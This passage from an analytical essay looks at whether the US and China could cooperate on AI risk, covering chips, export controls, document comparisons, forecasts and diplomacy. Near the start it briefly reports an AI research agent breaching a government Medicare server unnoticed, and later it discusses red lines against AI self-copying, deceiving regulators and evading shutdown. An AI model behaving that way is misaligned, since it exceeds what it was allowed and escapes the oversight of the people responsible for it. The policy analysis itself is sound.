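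Both incidents show that an AI system can cause trouble far from its developer without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Better security would probably have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, so in Keohane and Nye's terms the incidents demonstrate sensitivity but not yet vulnerability. Both began at a single American company, and neither harmed China. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents, but public counts include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

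An AI research assistant with no hostile purpose got into a government server, and nobody noticed for weeks. It is reasonable to infer that a more capable system with worse aims might do a great deal of harm in that time, but the incidents don't show that such a system would be impossible to contain.

### Chips, machines and minerals

The supply figures are better, and they show a very uneven relationship. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world total.

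Much of China's compute comes through routes that the US government is trying to close. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips in other countries supply about 24 per cent of China's compute and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. Because nobody can measure smuggling directly, Epoch AI extrapolates from indictments and press investigations. It estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s.

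Chinese factories are unlikely to produce replacements for these chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

Making better chips requires machines that China cannot freely buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that ASML has restricted exports of these machines to China, and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their rules on advanced chip-making technology. American chipmakers depend much less on China, which supplies just over 5 per cent of their equipment and materials, according to *New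 report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

That small share includes minerals that are hard to replace. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China is also the leading producer of germanium, which manufacturers use with gallium and antimony in semiconductors and military equipment.

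Both countries rely on Taiwan as well. The island makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, and even chips made in the United States go there for packaging, the final stage of assembly. Projects under way should raise American production capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still have only about 10 per cent of world output, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year. That gives both governments a strong reason to avoid war but little reason to limit AI.

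In a trade rupture short of war, China would probably suffer more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply. American companies would mostly lose customers. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), which argues for minimal controls, models a sudden, complete break and finds that American chip companies could lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese companies would pick up only about $9 billion of that, and South Korean companies $21 billion.

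Each country is therefore sensitive to what the other withholds, but how vulnerable it is depends on how long it has to adjust. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic for the United States, but expects that second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage. China would have to reproduce some of the world's most complicated machines, which would probably take longer than building gallium refineries.

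### Controls and replies, 2022–2026

Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). In August 2023 China began to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, the first high-tech metals it targeted in the dispute, according to Tom's Hardware (*China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) strengthened its chip controls in October 2023. On 2 December 2024 it issued new rules on chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to its blacklist, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2024). China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the same month.

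In 2025 the US-China dispute spread beyond chips. After President Trump announced worldwide tariffs in April, China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements. It extended those controls in October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), which also reports the April controls. Trump and Xi then reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its mineral ban for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which the United States delayed new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals.

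BIS put that bargain under strain on 16 November 2026 with a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. Until then, exporters needed a licence to ship these chips to China, or to a Chinese company anywhere, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a certain amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export law, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Singapore,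 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too. Computing for online recommendation systems is exempt, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States.

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reported that China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the rule violated what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027. The general licensing system and a ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, on 10 January.

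### How dependence becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of pressure. It argues that global networks often run through a few hubs, such as the messaging system SWIFT for international bank payments. Many writers on globalisation had instead expected economic ties to spread power among countries. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

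The November rule uses both effects. Licences let Washington cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's chips in other countries, and exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. China's mineral refineries are also a chokepoint. According to The Straits Times, China's controls in 2025 helped make Washington back down in the trade war.

This kind of leverage tends to weaken over time. A government that has lost access once expects to lose it again, so it develops substitutes, which gives its rival a reason to use the chokepoint before it stops working. Each may be acting defensively but look hostile to the other. In December 2025, for instance, the Trump administration cleared sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials hoped the sales would slow China's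 push for chips of its own, while Chinese regulators considered letting companies buy H200s only if they also invested in Chinese chips.

Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent in response to the November rule, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's main aim is to stop depending on the United States, and that it wants to do so within two or three years. That timeline looks very optimistic for AI chips, given the estimates of Huawei's output, but the Chinese government could still act on it.

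The controls may also affect how Beijing interprets safety proposals. Washington already limits China's AI development without its consent, citing national security. If American officials proposed a ceiling on training for safety reasons, Beijing could easily see it as another chip control. That would lower Beijing's estimate of American good faith (p in the game models), even if the proposal were sincere.

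### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag are fairly consistent. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, and Chan, the Brookings specialist, told a congressional committee that it was "several months or more". Caixin Global (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

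On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag has probably been shorter in 2026 than the seven-month average.

This lag is short given the difference in resources. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan testified, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Stricter enforcement of the chip rules may widen the gap, as Mint expects. But Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier for most of the time since 2023 despite the controls, so a forecast that they will now fall far behind deserves some caution.

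A narrow gap discourages restraint because the leader could lose its lead if it wrongly believed the other side had stopped too. Suppose the United States stopped for a year while China continued at its present speed. If China started seven months behind, it would finish the year five months ahead, whereas if it started two years behind, it would still be a year behind. The danger to the leader is probably smaller than this suggests, since a follower learns from the leader's products and may slow down when they stop improving. Still, American officials who thought this way would want very good evidence that China had stopped too.

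If the gap were wide, the leader would give up less by pausing, but the follower would have little to offer in return, and the leader might prefer to stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a bargain is easiest when the gap is neither wide nor narrow, but nobody knows how many months that would be.

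### Common risk or separate supply chains?

Xiao argues that the risks of AI are moving "toward greater interdependence" while politicians increasingly talk of a race. AI makes cyberattacks easier, may spread dangerous biological knowledge and gives small groups new abilities, and all of these problems cross borders. She recommends managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, and starting with modest steps such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises on system failures.

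Her case about shared risk is plausible, but she also cites supply chains as evidence that the two countries' AI industries are interdependent, and both governments are trying to reduce that dependence. China is pursuing its own chips. In November 2026, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Risks also can't always be separated from capabilities. An exercise about a malfunctioning agent can address risk alone, but a limit on training would reduce risk by restricting capabilities.

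Both trends can continue because they concern different ties. If China made all its own chips and the United States refined all its own gallium, an escaped AI agent could still move between them over the internet. But each country would lose less from a dispute and have less leverage over the other. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects American policy to settle between making deals over chip controls and enforcing them strictly, which would leave much of the mutual dependence in place for now.

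That dependence has supported a truce over trade, but so far it hasn't led to any restraint in AI. Shared exposure to AI risks is therefore a more promising basis for an AI agreement than the ties with the best data, though the measured losses are still small. Three days after the chip rule came out, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026). The dispute had not taken the subject off the agenda, but his statement committed him to very little.

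### Could one country avert the danger alone?

Jervis warned that a common fear is a poor basis for a regime if either side could remove the danger by giving way. In the incidents of 2026, the United States could have done so. An American company built and ran the agents, and Chinese restraint would not have kept them out of Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Like Australia, China is exposed to accidents that only Washington and the American companies can prevent at their source, so the dependence is still largely one-sided.

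The main effect of American restraint alone would be to delay more dangerous systems. If the present lags held, Chinese developers would reach the American level in about seven months, and anyone with enough chips could run an open-weight model at that level even sooner. Washington might achieve a longer delay if it stopped its own developers and also cut off China's access to rented and smuggled chips, which supply almost half of China's AI compute. But China would keep the rest, and Beijing would have even less reason to see the halt as a gesture of good faith. A Chinese halt alone would not cause even a delay, because American developers are already ahead.

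So neither country could hold off the danger from such systems for long without the other. But if the danger comes mainly from careless developers, each government can do a lot by regulating its own developers, and each may hope that the other will bear more of the burden. The incidents of 2026 look more like the result of carelessness. Closer supervision at OpenAI or a better-secured server in Canberra would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, and neither measure would have required an agreement with China.

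## Documents, forecasts and surveys on shared understanding

How much the United States and China need each other depends on whether the danger comes mainly from careless developers or from AI systems that nobody could control. The two governments are unlikely to agree on limits unless they share some view of which danger is greater.

Governments that agree on what the danger is may still disagree about its causes, and those that agree on both may disagree about what would count as restraint. For example, two governments could both fear that AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon, but one might blame models that anyone can download while the other blames companies that sell DNA without checking their customers. Even if both blamed the models, one might want to ban their release and the other only to test them first.

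Most of the evidence is what governments and experts have written or said, which may differ from what they believe. A government might warn about AI to look responsible or to slow a rival down, or keep quiet about a fear that would embarrass its own companies. Rules that officials and companies have to follow are probably better evidence of belief than speeches, because a government gives something up by writing them.

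### What 44 documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. The documents included regulations, technical standards, Chinese scholars' proposals for an AI law, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations, which diplomats write for everyone to sign, because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

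The researchers read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance measure each one discussed. Two of them independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material pointed the same way, moderate if they saw agreement alongside important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how consistently they had coded the passages, so the grades are informed judgements rather than measurements.

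| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

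The two countries agreed more about risks than about what to do about them. For instance, both thought users know too little about the AI systems they deal with, but their views on making developers disclose information had little in common.

We can also learn little about an international agreement from the two risks with strong overlap, transparency and reliability. Transparency here means how much a user can find out about a system, and reliability means that the system does what it should. Any government whose citizens use AI products has reason to want both, and it can pursue both by regulating its own market, whatever the other country does. Reliability also differs from control, because a model can perform perfectly in every test its developer sets and still pursue an unintended aim in a situation unlike its training.

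Loss of control falls under "dangerous capabilities", a category that also includes weapons, hacking and persuasion. The category has a moderate grade overall, but the degree of overlap varies widely within it. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, but little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a danger. They found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, though American documents discussed these abilities much more.

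Even where both sides named the same danger, they sometimes meant different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that recited a passage from a chemistry textbook might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. The institute later moved the item into a category of "red lines", which suggests the two approaches were getting closer. But a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards added chemical and biological weapons to a draft safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft.

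### Disagreement about causes

The documents differ more on causes. An American order restricting investment abroad treated the rival as part of the danger, because American money might help "countries of concern" improve their hacking. Many people in China see American restrictions as part of the problem. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers for an organisation based in Beijing, attributes the growing difficulty of governing AI partly to export controls and "technological blockades". It argues that these weaken countries' ability and willingness to deal with common risks.

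American officials defend chip controls as a safety measure, while Chinese experts count them among the causes of danger. This may help explain the weak overlap on controls over data and compute, which a limit on training would need. The overlap on registration is a little more encouraging. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Chinese scholars proposed licensing or registering models according to their compute or capability. However, the scholars' drafts were not law, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

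The revocation of Biden's order seriously weakens the whole comparison. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from that order. They acknowledge the problem and quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", but they expect continuity in some areas, such as export controls and standards.

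The leaders' recent statements suggest that the two governments have switched positions on loss of control. The Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents after Trump-Xi meet* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that AI development must always remain under human control. VOA reported that Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to be careful". Speeches aren't comparable with technical standards, so these remarks are only a hint that the pattern of 2024 has changed.

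### What experts and governments have signed together

The US and Chinese governments have both signed at least one document that mentions loss of control over AI, the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a 2023 AI safety summit in England. It acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, as well as possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The declaration didn't require any restraints, and the consensus behind it had weakened by the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. China didn't join the governments' statement there, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the commitments for companies.

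Scientists have agreed on more than governments have. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, researchers from China, the United States and other countries called for coordinated global action on AI risks in the Ditchley Statement. They then signed the Beijing Statement, which sets "red lines" that directly address loss of control, including that AI systems should not copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. The participants chose to attend, though, so their agreement doesn't show what most AI researchers in China or the United States think.

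The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 draws on a much broader group of more than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Its experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

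In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the most extreme of these futures, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people could. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Such a forecast could make an agreement seem urgent, but it depends on the assumption that recent trends will continue.

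### Do these experts form an epistemic community?

The scientists who signed the Beijing Statement come fairly close to Haas's definition. They want people to remain in control, believe certain AI abilities would threaten that control, and want governments to forbid those abilities.

Haas also required common standards for judging evidence, and it is less certain that these experts share them. To apply a red line against self-copying, they would have to agree on which test shows that a model can do it, how much help the model may receive during the test and how often it must succeed. Ozone researchers could measure the gases they worried about, but the available figures on AI are much less useful for assessing risks such as loss of control. The World Internet Conference cites a count of AI risk incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 per cent of these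 incidents concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The increase also reflects growth in the use of AI and the reporting of its failures, so two experts could accept the count and still disagree completely about loss of control.

The experts also have different policy aims. The World Internet Conference's report recommends a global system centred on the United Nations, while the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's report together, which makes it a product of international cooperation. Its contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but from no American AI developer.

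The scientists of the International Dialogues are therefore best described as an early epistemic community on loss of control. The wider field of AI safety consists of several overlapping groups. These divisions need not prevent influence, since the American experts who promoted arms control were also divided into factions. A more serious weakness is that nobody has shown that the scientists changed either government's view. Xi's phrase about human control resembles their language, but the Communist Party had its own reasons to want control over AI. Chinese rules on algorithms had long targeted systems that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. "Human control" could mean that engineers can always stop a system, or that the state can always supervise what the system tells people.

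### Forecasts that are decades apart

Experts also disagree about when dangerous systems might arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047.

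Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects some of the important changes much sooner. In May 2026 he estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Clark has a commercial interest in the technology, but he also sees it before most people do.

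Part of the gap comes from how the questions define AGI. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system might build its successor long before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant. In July 2026, the crowd's date on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so a change of definition alone moved the date by four years. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so its date of 2050 probably offers little reassurance.

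Disagreement about timing can block an agreement even when both sides fear the same thing. Suppose two governments agree that an uncontrollable AI system would cause each of them a loss of 30, in the units of the worked example. One puts the chance of such a system appearing within the next ten years at 10 per cent, so its expected loss L is 3 and it would match a rival's restraint. The other puts the chance at 1 per cent, so its L is 0.3 and it would race.

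In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population as a whole. A person can also like AI products and still fear that a much more capable system would escape control. The survey suggests that American leaders would face more public pressure to regulate AI than Chinese leaders, but it is poor evidence of how either public would view a treaty.

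### One technology with two names

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results, and the two governments used different names for the technology. The difference is a small test of how much shared meaning an agreement needs. The American wording in the table comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch by the state news agency Xinhua.

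| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence, about "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of an agreement on the name |

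Trump said he wanted the new name because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". After the talks, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, which China neither explicitly confirmed nor denied, according to Mint. When journalists asked about the American wording, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but the ministry still used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. In November, after the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still used "SI" and Xinhua still used "AI", according to Rediff's report of the talks.

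The governments evidently understood that both names referred to the same technology, which was enough to arrange a meeting. China did not thereby accept that today's systems are superintelligent, or that such systems are coming. The governments left open the more important question of what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* that, before the summit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had discussed a system for major incidents that affect national security. The passages on the channel in the two lists contain no such threshold. One government might therefore treat a model's leak of personal data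 as an incident while the other treats it as a domestic matter.

The word "superintelligence" could cause more trouble in a stricter agreement. AI researchers normally use it for a system far beyond human ability. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that sense in November 2026, when he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". The VOA article that reported both statements also quoted Trump saying that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", by which he meant the AI it already has. A treaty that simply prohibited superintelligence would ban every chatbot if the word had Trump's meaning, but only a future system if it had Wang's. Lawyers could add a definition, but it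 would have to specify which abilities make a system superintelligent, and experts have no agreed test for that.

### What each government would count as restraint

The governments seem furthest apart on restraint, although Trump has sometimes claimed otherwise. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Hindustan Times. After the summit, he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*). These accounts of Beijing's view are hard to reconcile, and both come from its rival, so neither is good evidence of what Beijing wants.

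Chinese accounts of China's position also vary. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, said after the summit that managing AI well meant guarding against misuse and loss of control. Four days later, a state media commentary republished as Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) listed disinformation, leaks of private data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious use as spreading risks. It said that AI must stay under human control, but did not include loss of control in that list. The commentary attributed the risks to governance lagging behind technical progress, which is a reason for more rules but not clearly a reason to slow development.

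China and the United States also disagree about who should make the rules. In September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, but that it is willing to keep talking to Washington directly (etnet, *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA).

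Washington's offers have been modest. Bessent said in November that, besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected one on how to keep human judgement in command. In the same speech, reported in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he warned against illusions about the differences between the US and China. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both considered at least minimal safeguards a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

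On 20 November Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together and that "whoever wins SI wins". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan interpreted this as a model in which the countries jointly manage risks while the United States keeps its advantage. If he is right, Washington understands restraint as safety measures that let the race continue. Beijing might accept this for incidents and testing, but it would have little reason to accept a limit on training that preserved the American advantage, since China would then stay permanently behind.

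### Agreeing only on what to avoid

Two governments can agree on a few outcomes that neither wants, even if their values and forecasts differ. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent accidental nuclear detonations despite their many disagreements, and Siddiqui and colleagues use their cooperation on nuclear safety as a precedent. The scientists' red lines work in the same way. A government can oppose AI systems that copy themselves without permission whether it expects them in 2028 or 2060, and whether it cares more about free speech or about public order.

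Different forecasts can even make a conditional promise easier to sign. Suppose two governments promise to stop training more capable models if a test shows that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of this within ten years has reason to sign because it expects the promise to restrict it very little, while one that sees a 50 per cent chance has reason to sign because it expects a great deal of protection. Neither has to persuade the other about the date.

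I think this reply is right about incident notification and many limits on uses, where a government gives up little until the agreed event happens, but it is less convincing for the rest. The governments would still need a common test, and the example of hazardous chemicals shows that tests with the same label can measure different things. They would also need some agreement on causes, because a government that wants to prevent loss of control may conclude that it is safest to build the most capable systems first. Jervis warned about this belief, and a shared list of bad outcomes does not change it.

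The hardest part of a conditional promise is timing, because it takes effect only once a dangerous ability has appeared, and by then the model exists and someone could steal or copy it. If the developer missed the ability in its own tests, the promise might take effect too late. A ceiling on training avoids this problem because it applies before any model has the ability. But a government would accept such a ceiling only if it already believed that the next models could be dangerous, which brings back the disagreement over forecasts that the conditional promise was meant to avoid.

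## The diplomatic record on trust between the United States and China

A promise to stop training when a test reveals a dangerous ability works only if each government believes the other's test results. Friendly statements at summits are poor evidence of such belief, since a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Diplomatic steps that involve sacrifice or risk are more useful evidence. A large sacrifice is evidence of a government's good faith, as with Kydd's costly signals, while accepting the risk of loss if the other side deceives it is evidence of its trust.

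Suppose a step brings a government a gain g if the other side is honest and a loss h if it is not. With p again standing for trust, the step is worth taking if pg is at least (1 − p)h, which means

p ≥ h/(g + h)

If a hotline offered a gain of 1 and risked a loss of 0.1, a government would set it up even if it saw only a 9 per cent chance that the other side was honest. For a limit on training with a gain of 2 and a possible loss of 3, it would need to see a 60 per cent chance. Nearly everything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2024 resembles the hotline in that it risks little, so these agreements are weak evidence of whether the two governments trust each other enough for a stricter one.

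### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in California six months earlier. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect concrete results and would not negotiate over their controls on technology. According to the two sides' separate accounts, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

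The Geneva talks required little from either side beyond its officials' time. Neither government changed its conduct because of what it heard, so neither would have lost much if the other had lied. The talks still lapsed, which suggests that neither government gave them much priority, although the American election that year also interfered.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, and the statement appears in the summaries that each government published after the meeting, so it is a political commitment rather than a treaty. It doesn't provide for inspections or define human control, and it doesn't cover the computers that warn of an attack or advise the people who decide.

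The United States gave up nothing in Lima, since it had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China moved a little further, because two months earlier it had declined to endorse a document with similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul. But neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so each had its own reasons to keep the promise, and in Keohane's terms the statement is closer to harmony than to cooperation. Making the promise also left neither side more vulnerable if the other broke it. If China secretly let a computer decide on a launch, Americans would be in greater danger whether or not their own president had made the promise.

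### A dialogue run by trade officials

Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. American and Soviet negotiators had also used the phrase for competing purposes in 1991.

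The first session of the US–China AI dialogue took four months to arrange. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue within their existing trade talks and held the first session during the 20–23 September round. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said later sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

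Putting AI into the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. A government that walked out over AI would also put tariff cuts at risk, and Keohane thought this kind of link between issues would help governments keep their promises. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks, and neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that tests AI models.

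### What the incident channel lacks

At the Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents, the most concrete result so far. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed the channel and also wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

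A working channel would expose both governments to some deception, which the Geneva and Lima meetings did not. Suppose Chinese state hackers use an AI agent to break into an American power company, and Beijing falsely reports that a research agent has escaped. If Washington believes the report, it may hold back a response it would otherwise have made. Honest reports are also risky, because they reveal to a rival that a developer has lost control of a model, and perhaps which systems are easy to break into. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

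Neither government has taken these risks yet, because they have only agreed to set up the channel. On 19 November they still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

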